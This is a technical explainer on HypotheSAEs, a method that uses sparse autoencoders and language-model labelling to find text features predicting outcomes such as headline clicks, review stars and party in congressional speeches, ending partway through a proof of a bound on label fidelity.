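# Finding what predicts an outcome in text with sparse autoencoders

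## The problem and the tools it needs

Many collections of text pair each text with an outcome, such as news headlines with their clicks, restaurant reviews with their star ratings, or speeches in Congress with the speaker's party. Researchers in economics, political science, medicine and marketing want to know which features of the text predict the outcome. In one recent family of methods, they find these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites a numerical summary of a text as a combination of a few parts. A language model then describes in words the parts that help predict the outcome. Most of this work builds on HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*.

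Take headlines: which features of a headline predict clicks? The usual data come from Upworthy, an American media site that tested several versions of the headline and picture for its articles. The site's software assigned each visitor at random to one version and counted the clicks. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, published the record for January 2013 to April 2015, which holds 32,487 experiments and about 538 million views. For one story about gas drilling, a headline on New York's last chance to preserve its water supply drew 15 clicks from 2,675 views. Another, which cast Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to fracking, drew 34 from 2,734, more than twice the click rate. Chance decided who saw which headline, so apart from noise the headline itself must explain such a gap. (Part of the archive is less clean. Matias, Munger and colleagues, in a *Correction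 to* their article, later warned that faulty randomisation may have affected 7,004 experiments, or 22%.)

It is hard to guess what in a text predicts an outcome. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) showed people pairs of headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which was catchier. The respondents did no better than chance.

The general task is to take $N$ texts, each with an outcome, and produce a short list of natural-language statements. Each statement links something a text may contain to a higher or lower outcome, such as "Headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks." These statements are hypotheses because they still have to be tested on texts that weren't used to find them. For Upworthy, Movva and colleagues take the most and least clicked headlines from each experiment, shuffle the two, and define the outcome as whether the first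 one got more clicks.

### Prediction without an explanation

A model's predictions can be useful to a publisher even if a researcher learns nothing from the model. Ye and colleagues fitted a plain linear regression on 12,376 Upworthy experiments, using 256 numbers that a language model had computed from each headline. The regression picked the winner in 46% of 3,263 other experiments, compared with 33% for a random pick. A publisher can use such predictions, and Ye and colleagues go on to combine them with live experiments. But the 256 numbers are unlabeled, so an editor can't tell from their coefficients what to change in a headline.

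Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, ran into the same problem with faces. They trained a neural network to predict, from a defendant's mug shot, whether a judge would jail that person before trial. The face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the decisions. Controlling for age, gender, race and the facial traits psychologists had already studied barely reduced its predictive power. So the network had picked up something new, but because the network was itself a black box, nobody could say what.

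They want hypotheses stated in words because people can apply them to new situations. Someone who knows that skin colour affects detention can ask whether it also affects police decisions and design a test, but knowing only that judges jail one group of defendants more than another is no help in the next courtroom. They therefore want a hypothesis to be new, understandable and testable, and to correlate with the outcome in the data. They leave it to later experiments to establish whether the link is causal.

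There is some evidence that readable models transfer better to new settings. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a comparison in which black-box algorithms outperformed economic models of risk-taking within one setting but did worse when applied to another. However, the economic models were equations based on theory, so this is only suggestive for one-line statements about headlines.

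### Older ways of finding patterns in text

The simplest approach is to count words and phrases and compare the counts between texts with high and low outcomes, but the results need interpreting. In speeches to Congress, for example, Democrats use the phrase "oil companies" more often, but Movva and colleagues note that the count alone doesn't show whether the speaker is praising the companies or attacking them. A common variant counts words from ready-made dictionaries, such as a dictionary of emotional language. Banerjee and Urminsky (2024) did this for Upworthy headlines in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, choosing the qualities to measure from earlier research. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it tests only qualities that someone has already thought of.

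Topic models group words that tend to occur in the same texts and describe each text as a mixture of the groups. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) used a topic model and sentiment dictionaries to relate Upworthy headlines to their click rates. A topic model returns lists of words or documents, and a person must still work out what each list has in common. Topics are also poorly suited to relating these headlines to clicks, because the headlines in each Upworthy experiment all advertise the same article and differ mainly in how they present it.

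A newer option is to show a language model some texts with a high outcome and some with a low one, and ask it what sets them apart. Its answers are in plain words, which removes the reading problem, but only a few examples fit in a prompt. Ludwig and Mullainathan use a simple model to explain why having so few is a problem. Suppose every text has 100 yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin flip, and only one of them matters. Two texts with different outcomes will differ on about 50 features, so one pair leaves about 50 equally good explanations, all but one of them false. Each further pair eliminates roughly three quarters of the remaining false ones, but only if the outcome has no noise, and clicks are very noisy.

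Ye and colleagues found results consistent with this. With two or five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 picked the winning headline at most 40% of the time, and putting wrong answers in the examples made no significant difference. These figures come from 2024 models and are out of date, but the statistical limits of having few examples apply to any reader, human or machine.

### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

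A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a whole text. The OpenAI model that Movva and colleagues use produces 1,536 numbers per text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings capture far more than word counts do, but no single number in the list means anything by itself. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that each number contributes to many concepts, each of which is spread over many numbers.

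This packing is called superposition. A space of 1,536 dimensions has room for only 1,536 mutually perpendicular directions, and texts contain many more concepts, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, point out that this arrangement is useful only if few concepts are present at once, because otherwise the overlaps cause too much interference.

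An SAE tries to undo the packing. It has a layer of $M$ units, called latents. For each text it computes an activation $z_j$ for every latent, sets all but the $k$ largest to zero, and rebuilds the embedding as

$$\hat{e} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_M d_M,$$

where $d_j$ is a direction belonging to latent $j$ and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the network until $\hat{e}$ comes as close as possible to the true embedding $e$. The outcome plays no part in it.

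Suppose that embeddings of restaurant reviews had just three numbers, and that an SAE had four latents, at most two of them active at a time. Let $b$ be zero and the directions be:

- rude staff: (1, 0, 0)
- illness after the meal: (0, 1, 0)
- plans to return: (0, 0, 1)
- pizza: (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The review "Great pizza, we'll be back" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 1). Taken one number at a time, the embedding looks like a blend of rudeness, illness and plans to return. That blend would rebuild it exactly, but needs three latents. If at most two are allowed, the only combination that rebuilds it exactly is pizza at 1 and plans to return at 1.

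Sparsity tends to give each latent one meaning, roughly because a dataset may contain thousands of concepts while each text contains only a handful. The most efficient way to rebuild such texts from a few latents is to give each concept its own latent. A latent that mixed pizza with illness would introduce an error whenever a review mentioned one without the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that sparse reconstruction recovers the true directions when each example really does combine a few directions out of many.

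This is only a tendency, because the training objective doesn't refer to meaning. O'Neill and colleagues tested how well it holds on abstracts of scientific papers. One language model named each latent based on the abstracts that activated it most, and a second model used the name to predict which other abstracts would activate it. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science, depending on the SAE, and 0.85 to 0.98 in astrophysics.

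*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists some latents from the HypotheSAEs datasets. The latents from headlines include ones for protest, how-to questions and cats. Those from congressional speeches include one for the national debt and one for people named Katie or Kathryn.

### Choosing latents and testing them

Most latents will have little to do with the outcome, and the lasso is a way of discarding those. It is a regression that chooses coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

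$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j z_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|,$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome of text $i$ and $z_{ij}$ the activation of latent $j$ on it. The first term is the prediction error and the second a charge on the size of the coefficients. A latent that reduces the error by less than it costs gets a coefficient of exactly zero. Here are five reviews for the toy SAE:

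| Review | Rude staff | Illness | Plans to return | Pizza | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great pizza, we'll be back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Waiter insulted us over a cold pizza | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lovely evening, already booked again | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Two of us were sick all night | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It's a pizza place, it's fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With a small penalty $\lambda$, the lasso predicts 3 stars, plus about 2 if the review mentions plans to return and minus about 2 if it mentions rude staff or illness. The coefficient for pizza is zero because reviews with and without it both average 3 stars. With a larger penalty, only the coefficient for plans to return stays nonzero. Results on real data are less clear. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that when two predictors are closely correlated, a small change in the sample can shift the weight from one to the other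 while barely changing the accuracy of the predictions.

Searching through many latents will also turn up patterns that exist only in the data at hand, a problem called overfitting. Out of 1,000 latents with no relation to the outcome, about 50 will pass a conventional 5% significance test by luck. The remedy, which Liang describes as essential for flexible algorithms, is to set some texts aside before the search and judge the result on those alone. For headlines, Movva and colleagues train on about 8,800 pairs, use 1,000 more to tune settings and hold out 4,400 for the final test. They also make sure that no headline appears in both the training and held-out sets, because Upworthy sometimes reused headlines across experiments. In the final test, a language model judges which held-out texts fit the latent's description in words, and the latent's activations are not used.

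For outcomes with two values, such as winning or losing, the usual measure of a predictor is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a predictor scores two winning headlines 0.9 and 0.4, and two losing ones 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks the winner higher in three of the four winner-loser pairs, so its AUC is 0.75.

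Single hypotheses usually score much lower because most texts lack any given feature, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as half. A feature present in 10% of winners and 5% of losers is twice as common among winners, but its AUC is only 0.525. Human behaviour is also hard to predict. Ludwig and Mullainathan put the AUC at around 0.99 for telling dogs from cats in photographs, and at 0.625 for their own mug-shot model.

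### Where the idea came from

The first SAEs were trained on images, and their latents detected features such as edges. For text, *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) credits Faruqui and colleagues with the idea that an embedding is a sum of a few feature vectors. The recent wave of SAE research began with attempts to interpret the internals of language models, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the internal activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The latents scored higher on an automated test of interpretability than single neurons or the directions that older matrix methods find, but the advantage shrank in the later layers and almost disappeared by the last.

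In August 2024, O'Neill and colleagues moved the technique from a model's internal activations to embeddings of whole texts. They trained separate SAEs on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, and used the latents to steer a search engine. HypotheSAEs, released in February 2025 and presented that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, added a step that finds which latents predict an outcome. Researchers still disagree about how useful SAEs are in general, but Peng and colleagues argue that they work best when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for.

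HypotheSAEs has an aim close to that of Ludwig and Mullainathan, who observed that scientists test ideas carefully but come up with them by intuition, and proposed using machine learning as a source of ideas. To describe in words what their mug-shot network was detecting, they used software to morph faces until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell, and showed the resulting pairs to paid participants. The participants named two differences, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". Other participants then rated real mug shots for these traits, and defendants who scored high on either were more likely to go free. Ludwig and Mullainathan used outsiders because researchers who interpret their own morphs may read their own ideas into them.

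Ludwig and Mullainathan first train a predictor on the outcome and then try to find out what it responds to. HypotheSAEs reverses this order. It first trains an SAE, whose latents people can probably name, and uses the outcome only to choose among them. Ludwig and Mullainathan had considered searching only among predictors that people can understand, but dropped the idea because that set usually can't be defined mathematically. The latents of an SAE are a rough, practical substitute for it.

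A language model also replaces the paid participants who named the patterns. In September 2025, Liang still considered it an open empirical question whether language models can describe a black box's patterns in words, and suspected that existing knowledge might limit them. Ludwig and Mullainathan concede a similar limit for their human participants, because a procedure that relies on someone to name the pattern cannot produce a concept that person does not yet have.

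## The method step by step

HypotheSAEs turns texts and their outcomes into $H$ hypotheses. Movva and colleagues train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, select the $H$ latents that best predict the outcome, have a language model label them, and test the labels on held-out texts. They set $H$ to 20 for each of their three main datasets (Upworthy headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress).

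One latent from the headline data illustrates all four steps. Its label is "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared". One headline that activates it strongly is about people trying to rescue a hurt dog from a bush, and ends with "What They Found Was A Big Surprise."

In *HypotheSAEs*, the documentation for the method's public code, Movva suggests first fitting an ordinary penalised regression from the embeddings to the outcome, to check that the embeddings predict it at all. If the regression finds no signal on held-out texts, the SAE probably won't either, since all its information comes from the embeddings.

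Long texts also need preparation, because a language model struggles to say what ten long documents have in common. Movva recommends summarising any text over roughly 500 words, or cutting it into chunks and giving each chunk the outcome of the whole text. In the original experiments, Movva and colleagues cut speeches into chunks of ten sentences and kept at most five chunks per speech. They put all chunks of a speech in either the training set or the held-out set, and used only one chunk from each held-out speech.

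### Training the SAE

Written with matrices, the SAE's two operations on an embedding $e$ are:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(e - b) + b_{enc})\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b.$$

The first formula is the encoder, which computes a score for every latent. The second is the decoder, which is the same sum of directions as before. $W_{enc}$ has one row per latent, and the columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions $d_j$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores, and ReLU then sets any negative ones among them to zero, so a text can have fewer than $k$ active latents. The vector $b$ starts out as the geometric median of the training embeddings, which is roughly the embedding of a typical text, so the latents describe how a text differs from a typical one.

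The pizza review from the toy example, with embedding (0.6, 0.8, 1), shows why the TopK step matters. If both constants are zero and each row of $W_{enc}$ equals its latent's direction, as it does at the start of training in HypotheSAEs, the scores are 0.6 for rude staff, 0.8 for illness, 1 for plans to return, and $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$ for pizza. With all four latents, the decoder would output (1.2, 1.6, 1), which counts the first two numbers twice. With $k = 2$, TopK keeps only pizza and plans to return, and the decoder outputs exactly (0.6, 0.8, 1).

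Training minimises the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction, $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$. A latent that is never in the top $k$ does not affect the reconstruction, so training never adjusts it and it stays useless. Such latents are called dead. In HypotheSAEs, a latent counts as dead after 256 consecutive training steps without selection, or about 131,000 texts at 512 texts per step.

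To revive dead latents, Movva and colleagues add a second term to the loss. It takes the part of the embedding that the active latents failed to rebuild, $e - \hat{e}$, and measures how well the dead latents can rebuild that:

$$L = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert W_{dec}\,z^{aux} - (e - \hat{e}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $z^{aux}$ holds the scores of the highest-scoring dead latents, at most $2k$ of them. The extra term pushes these latents to capture what the SAE still misses, and its small weight of 1/32 keeps it from disturbing the main task.

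### How many latents

The number of latents $M$ limits how many concepts the SAE can learn across the dataset, and $k$ limits how many it can use for one text. Together they determine how fine-grained the concepts are. In Movva and colleagues' example of restaurant reviews, an SAE with $(M, k) = (16, 4)$ might have a single latent for mentions of price. At $(32, 4)$ that latent might split into one for high prices and one for low prices, and at $(32, 8)$ a latent might track something as minor as the number of exclamation marks. Larger values also produce more latents that are redundant or impossible to interpret.

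They choose $M$ and $k$, both powers of two, by trial. For each candidate pair, they train an SAE, select $H$ latents, and measure how well these predict the outcome on texts set aside for tuning. The outcome therefore influences which SAE they use, although it isn't used to train any of them. They chose (1024, 32) for reviews and (4096, 32) for speeches.

For headlines they trained two SAEs, (256, 8) and (32, 4), and pooled the 288 latents. Combining them gives the selection step both broad and narrow concepts, and it improved prediction on the tuning set. A still larger SAE did not improve prediction, perhaps because the dataset had only about 14,000 headline pairs in total.

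The SAEs for headlines and reviews are small, with fewer latents than the embedding's 1,536 dimensions. SAEs used to study the insides of language models usually have more latents than the vectors they reconstruct have dimensions, and the largest have around ten million. The headline and review SAEs are far too small to separate every concept the embedding might contain. Movva and colleagues consider this acceptable because they only want the concepts that matter within one kind of text. But a concept too rare to help much with reconstruction may never get a latent, however strongly it predicts the outcome.

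For new datasets, Movva suggests starting with $(M, k) = (64, 4)$ for about 1,000 texts, $(256, 8)$ for about 10,000 and $(1024, 8)$ for about 100,000. Larger datasets can support a larger $M$, while $k$ should depend on how long and complex each text is.

The code also offers two changes to the SAE that the published results did not use:

- A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the embedding several times, for example from its first 64 latents, then its first 256, then all 1,024. The early latents must therefore stay broad, which counteracts the splitting of concepts. Movva notes that this option has not had thorough testing.
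- Batch Top-K selects the largest activations across a whole batch of texts, so that a short headline can use fewer latents than a complicated one. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, warn that this can become an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with very high activations crowd out weaker but more informative ones.

### Selecting latents

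The trained SAE turns $N$ texts into a table of activations with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. The lasso then predicts the outcome from the columns, using squared error for star ratings and the logistic version for outcomes with two values. A binary search on the penalty $\lambda$ finds a value that leaves exactly $H$ latents. For example, if $H$ is 20 and a penalty of 0.1 leaves 35 latents while 0.2 leaves 12, the search tries 0.15 next and continues until 20 latents remain.

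Headlines need one adjustment, because the outcome belongs to a pair. Movva and colleagues train the SAE on individual headlines, compute activations for both members of each pair, and give the lasso the difference:

$$\Delta z = z^A - z^B.$$

Suppose headline A has an activation of 2 on the surprise latent and 1.5 on a latent for cats, while headline B has 0 and 1.5. Subtracting B's activations from A's gives 2 for surprise and 0 for cats, so much of the shared topic cancels out. The surprise latent was one of the 20 that remained after selection.

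The code also offers two simpler alternatives to the lasso that score each latent by itself. One ranks latents by the correlation between activation and outcome. The other uses a version of the separation score that subtracts the average outcome of texts where the latent is off from the average outcome of the texts with the highest activations (100 by default).

The two rules favour different latents. For a latent that is simply on or off, and on in a share $p$ of texts, the correlation with the outcome is

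$$\text{correlation} = \text{separation} \times \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_y},$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. A latent that is on in half of all texts and has a separation of 0.1 therefore gets about the same correlation as one that is on in 1% of texts and has a separation of 0.5. Ranking by separation would put the rare latent far ahead. It would also pick up more noise. With 100 texts in each group and an outcome that is a coin flip, chance alone would give about 20 of 4,096 unrelated latents a separation of 0.2 or more in either direction.

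The two simple rules ignore overlap between latents. If five latents all respond to mentions of rude staff, all five may rank near the top, whereas the lasso tends to keep only those that improve the prediction beyond what the others provide. The lasso is slower, especially in its logistic form. For large datasets, an older page for the software package, *HypotheSAEs*, suggests using squared error even when the outcome has two values, which was faster and made little difference to the results.

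In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) compared two selection rules, the lasso and the separation score, on summaries of bills in Congress. They sorted the summaries into two groups with known differences and scored how well each rule recovered three of these differences. When the relevant topics were as common as the others, the lasso reached an F1 of 0.39 and the separation score 0.34. When the topics were rarer, both scored between 0.22 and 0.24. These gaps are all smaller than the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence for the lasso at best. Because the latents are fixed before selection, researchers can change the rule without retraining the sparse autoencoder, and Xu and colleagues use this to build rules that account for covariates.

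### Labelling the latents

The method now has 20 latents that predict the outcome, but none has a label yet. For each latent, Movva and colleagues show GPT-4o ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a feature that the first ten share and the other ten lack. The label should be concrete, and as specific as possible while still covering every strong example. For instance, if all the strong texts mention golden or Labrador retrievers, the label should be "mentions retriever dogs" rather than "mentions dogs".

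The weak examples still activate the latent a little, so Movva and colleagues use them as hard negatives, which are close enough to the concept to rule out sloppy labels. One weakly activating headline for the surprise latent suggests that your cable package may be "An Elaborate Illusion". A vague label such as "reveals that something is not what it seems" might fit both this headline and the example about the dog in the bush, but "surprised or shocked" fits only the example about the dog.

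The cutoff for strong examples is a matter of judgement. For reviews and speeches, they come from the top tenth of the latent's positive activations, and for headlines from the top fifth. Weak examples come from the bottom tenth by default. In a small dataset, the texts in the top tenth may share something much more specific than the latent's usual meaning. With 10,000 texts and an SAE of size (256, 8), the average latent is active on at most about 310 texts, so its top tenth is only about 30. In a set of Wikipedia articles, using the top tenth produced labels like "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that responded to European leaders in general.

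Movva and colleagues widened the range there until the labels were about as broad as the dataset's topics. That is reasonable if the researcher knows what level of detail would be useful. But they also used these articles to test whether the method recovers known topics, and someone with a new dataset would have no list of known topics to guide the choice of range.

### Scoring a label's fidelity

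GPT-4o's first label may be wrong, so it proposes three per latent, each based on a different random sample of texts. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then annotates 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts for each candidate, answering whether the text fits the label. The label's fidelity is the F1 score of these annotations, with the strong texts as the ones that should fit. Suppose a label fits 80 of the 100 strong texts and 10 of the 100 weak ones. Its precision is 80/90, its recall is 80/100, and

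$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80 + 10 + 20} = 0.84.$$

The candidate with the highest F1 becomes the latent's label. The average fidelity that Movva and colleagues report across the 60 selected latents in their three main datasets is also 0.84.

This average overstates how well the labels describe the latents on ordinary texts. The 200 texts all activate the latent at least slightly, but in an SAE of size (256, 8) the average latent is off in about 97% of texts. A label could also fit many texts where the latent is off without lowering its score, as long as it separated strong activations from weak ones. The fidelity score is therefore more useful for choosing among the three candidate labels than for measuring how accurate the chosen label is.

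Most SAE research checks labels differently. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model reads only the label and predicts which tokens (words or pieces of words) will activate the latent. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. HypotheSAEs requires only a yes or no for each whole text, because its hypotheses later take that form. Movva and colleagues also tried choosing labels by how well the annotations explained the variation in activations, using 100 top-activating and 100 random texts. The resulting hypotheses did not predict the outcome significantly better or worse.

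They tested other changes to the labelling procedure on the top 100 latents for restaurant reviews, comparing the F1 of the labels before and after each change:

| Change | Effect on average F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 candidate label instead of 3 | −0.04 |
| 5 candidate labels instead of 3 | +0.01 |
| 10 example texts instead of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 example texts instead of 20 | No effect |
| One list sorted by activation, with the values shown | −0.06 |
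| Reasoning step by step before answering | −0.03, not significant |
| Less or more randomness in the model's output | −0.01, not significant |
| Highest-activating and random texts instead of strong and weak | Not significant |

The format of the examples had the largest effect. GPT-4o did better with two plain groups than with a ranked list, even though the list contained more information. Using the very highest activations together with random texts made the labels more specific, which raised precision and lowered recall but had less effect on the average score.

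Even the significant differences may not matter much. When Movva and colleagues skipped the fidelity check on the speeches and used GPT-4o's first label for each latent, 14 of the 20 hypotheses were significant instead of 15, and the joint AUC was still 0.70. They tried this on only one dataset, and labelling lost almost no predictive power on that dataset anyway.

### Testing the labels on held-out texts

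For the final test, GPT-4o-mini reads each held-out text with each label and answers yes or no, giving a short reason from the text. Its instructions are to answer no when uncertain. For the reviews, 20 labels and 10,000 held-out texts make 200,000 annotations. Movva and colleagues then fit one regression on all the labels together:

$$y_i = \alpha + \gamma_1 a_{i1} + \gamma_2 a_{i2} + \dots + \gamma_H a_{iH} + \text{error},$$

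where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if text $i$ fits label $j$ and 0 otherwise. For outcomes with two values they use the logistic version. A hypothesis counts as significant if its coefficient $\gamma_j$ differs from zero with a p-value below 0.0025. This is the usual 0.05 divided by 20, known as the Bonferroni correction, and it keeps the chance of even one false positive among the 20 at or below about 5%.

For headlines, 15 of the 20 labels passed, including the surprise label. The surprise label has a separation score of 0.16, so the chance of winning is 16 percentage points higher where the label fits than where it doesn't. Its AUC is only 0.56, while all 20 labels together reach 0.69.

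The two measures can rank the same feature very differently. "Mentions photography, images, or visual representations" has the highest separation score on the headline list, 0.26, but an AUC of only 0.51, presumably because few headlines have the feature. An editor might care about the separation score because it describes what goes with using the feature. The AUC is closer to a measure of how much of the overall pattern in clicks the feature explains.

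Significance in the joint regression depends on what a label adds when the other 19 are held fixed. If two labels fit exactly the same texts, the regression can't separate their effects, so the count of significant hypotheses penalises repetition. Some repetition still remains. For headlines, "Mentions a surprising or unexpected action or outcome" and the label about being surprised or shocked are both significant, possibly because the two SAEs for headlines can capture similar concepts at different levels of detail.

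A hypothesis can also be significant in the joint regression while predicting almost nothing by itself. In the speeches, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" is significant but has a separation score of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.50. Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to have given a speech that fits it, and the difference appears only after accounting for the other labels. Checking the separation score helps readers avoid wrongly concluding that one party talks more about growth.

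### What the current code does

The original runs used language models from 2024. By May 2026, the public code had moved to GPT-5.2 for labels and GPT-5-mini for annotations. Its other defaults also differ from the published procedure:

| Setting | Published experiments | Default in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lasso | Correlation or separation score |
| Strong examples | 10 from the top tenth or fifth | The 10 with the highest activations |
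| Contrasting examples | 10 with weak activations | 10 random texts with zero activation |
| Candidate labels per latent | 3 | 1 |
| Significance level before correction | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Labelling model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Annotating model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |

The documentation lists correlation as the default selection rule in one place and the separation score in another. With 20 hypotheses, the looser significance level raises the threshold from 0.0025 to 0.005, so the number of significant hypotheses found with the default settings isn't directly comparable to the published counts. The defaults also favour narrower labels. Movva acknowledges this and recommends drawing strong examples from the top tenth or fifth if the labels are too specific.

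Newer models probably write better labels, but the F1 differences in the labelling tests were all measured with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and may not hold for them. Movva and colleagues expected that step-by-step reasoning, which made no difference for GPT-4o, could help models trained to reason.

### SAEs on token activations

HypotheSAEs compresses each text into one embedding and then decomposes it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead start from the internal activations of a language model, which has a separate vector for every token. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, apply an existing SAE with 65,536 latents to every token, and keep each latent's highest activation in the text. This gives one list of activations per text, much like a row in the HypotheSAEs table.

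The SAE comes from the company Goodfire, which released it openly in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Because it is already trained, researchers can apply the method to datasets too small to train their own SAE. However, its latents reflect its training data, a million chatbot conversations, and may not match the distinctions that matter in restaurant reviews or speeches.

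A language model wrote each latent's label from ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that don't, and the same labels are used for every later dataset. Jiang and colleagues found some of them unreliable. When they compared how different chatbots answer the same questions, they had the 200 most distinctive latents relabelled, asked a language model to condense the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, and had another model check each hypothesis against every answer.

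They select latents by the share of texts in one dataset that activate the latent minus the share in the other. If the outcome is which dataset a text belongs to, this ranks latents the same way as their individual AUCs, because the AUC of a yes-or-no predictor is 0.5 plus half that difference. The difference in shares therefore favours common features, whereas the separation score favours rare ones with a large effect. Both scores treat each latent separately and ignore overlap between latents.

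How a latent's activations are combined across tokens also matters. Suppose a latent has an activation of 5 on one token in a 100-token text and 0 on the rest. The maximum is 5, but the average is 0.05, so averaging would nearly erase a single mention of food poisoning in a long review. With the maximum, though, one stray token can mark the whole text.

Averaging can also happen before or after the SAE. *SLAM* (2026), which looks for latents that respond to sentence structure, applies the SAE to each token and then averages the resulting activations. Averaging first would give the SAE an average of many token vectors, though it was trained only on single ones, and would blur the word-order differences that *SLAM* depends on.

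That objection doesn't hold for an SAE trained on averages. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares SAEs for single tokens with SAEs for averages over chunks of text. General, reusable concepts made up 34.8% of the latents in a chunk-level SAE, compared with 17.2% in a token-level one. Since hypotheses are about whole texts, this gives some support for working with larger units, as HypotheSAEs does with its embeddings. But these percentages only show how common such concepts are among the latents, and a general concept may not predict clicks, stars or votes.

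## Why a faithful label should predict too

HypotheSAEs selects latents by their activations, but the final test uses only their labels. A latent could predict star ratings well and still have a label that predicts nothing. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between how well a latent predicts the outcome and how well its label does.

Selecting among labels directly, without the latents, would avoid the problem, but judging 1,024 labels on 200,000 training reviews would take about 205 million annotations. The SAE computes all of a review's activations in one quick pass. Selecting on activations is a sensible shortcut only if a label keeps most of its latent's predictive power.

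### The proposition

Let $Z$ be 1 for texts where the latent's activation exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 for texts that fit the label and 0 otherwise. The outcome $Y$ must lie between 0 and 1. The party and winning-headline outcomes already do, and star ratings do after subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. $S(Z)$ and $S(\hat{Z})$ are the separation scores of the latent and the label.

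Two numbers measure how well the label matches the latent:

- Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent.
- Recall is the share of texts activating the latent that fit the label.

The proposition is then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}.$$

The denominator is the probability that a text doesn't fit the label or the probability that the latent is off, whichever is smaller. Most latents are rarely active and most concepts rarely appear, so the denominator is usually close to 1.

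The numerator uses the worse of precision and recall because a wrong label can score perfectly on either one alone. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a neuron that is active only for pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" scores 1 on both measures, while "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, and "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67.

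For a worked example, take 1,600 texts and a latent that is active on 5% of them. Its label has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9:

| | Latent on | Latent off |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the label | 72 | 18 |
| Doesn't fit | 8 | 1,502 |

The label fits 90 texts, so the smaller "off" probability is 1,510/1,600, or 0.944. The bound $\delta$ is 0.2/0.944, about 0.21. If the latent has a separation score of 0.30, the label's score must be at least about 0.09. In star ratings, if the latent separates reviews by 1.2 stars, the label must separate them by at least about a third of a star.

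### The proof

The proof first compares the 90 texts that fit the label with the 80 that activate the latent. The groups share 72 texts, so their average outcomes can differ only because of the 18 texts that are just in the label's group and the 8 that are just in the latent's. Write $a$ for 1 minus precision (18/90) and $b$ for 1 minus recall (8/80). Let $y_{11}$ be the average outcome of the shared texts, $y_{10}$ that of texts that only fit the label, and $y_{01}$ that of texts that only activate the latent. The difference between the two groups' averages is

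$$(1-a)\,y_{11} + a\,y_{10} - (1-b)\,y_{11} - b\,y_{01} = (b-a)\,y_{11} + a\,y_{10} - b\,y_{01}.$$

All outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the difference is largest when $y_{10}$ is 1 and $y_{01}$ is 0, which leaves $(b-a)\,y_{11} + a$. This lies between $a$ and $b$, so it is at most the larger of the two. Swapping the roles of label and latent gives the same limit in the other direction. The averages therefore differ by at most $m$, the larger of $a$ and $b$, which equals 1 minus the smaller of precision and recall.

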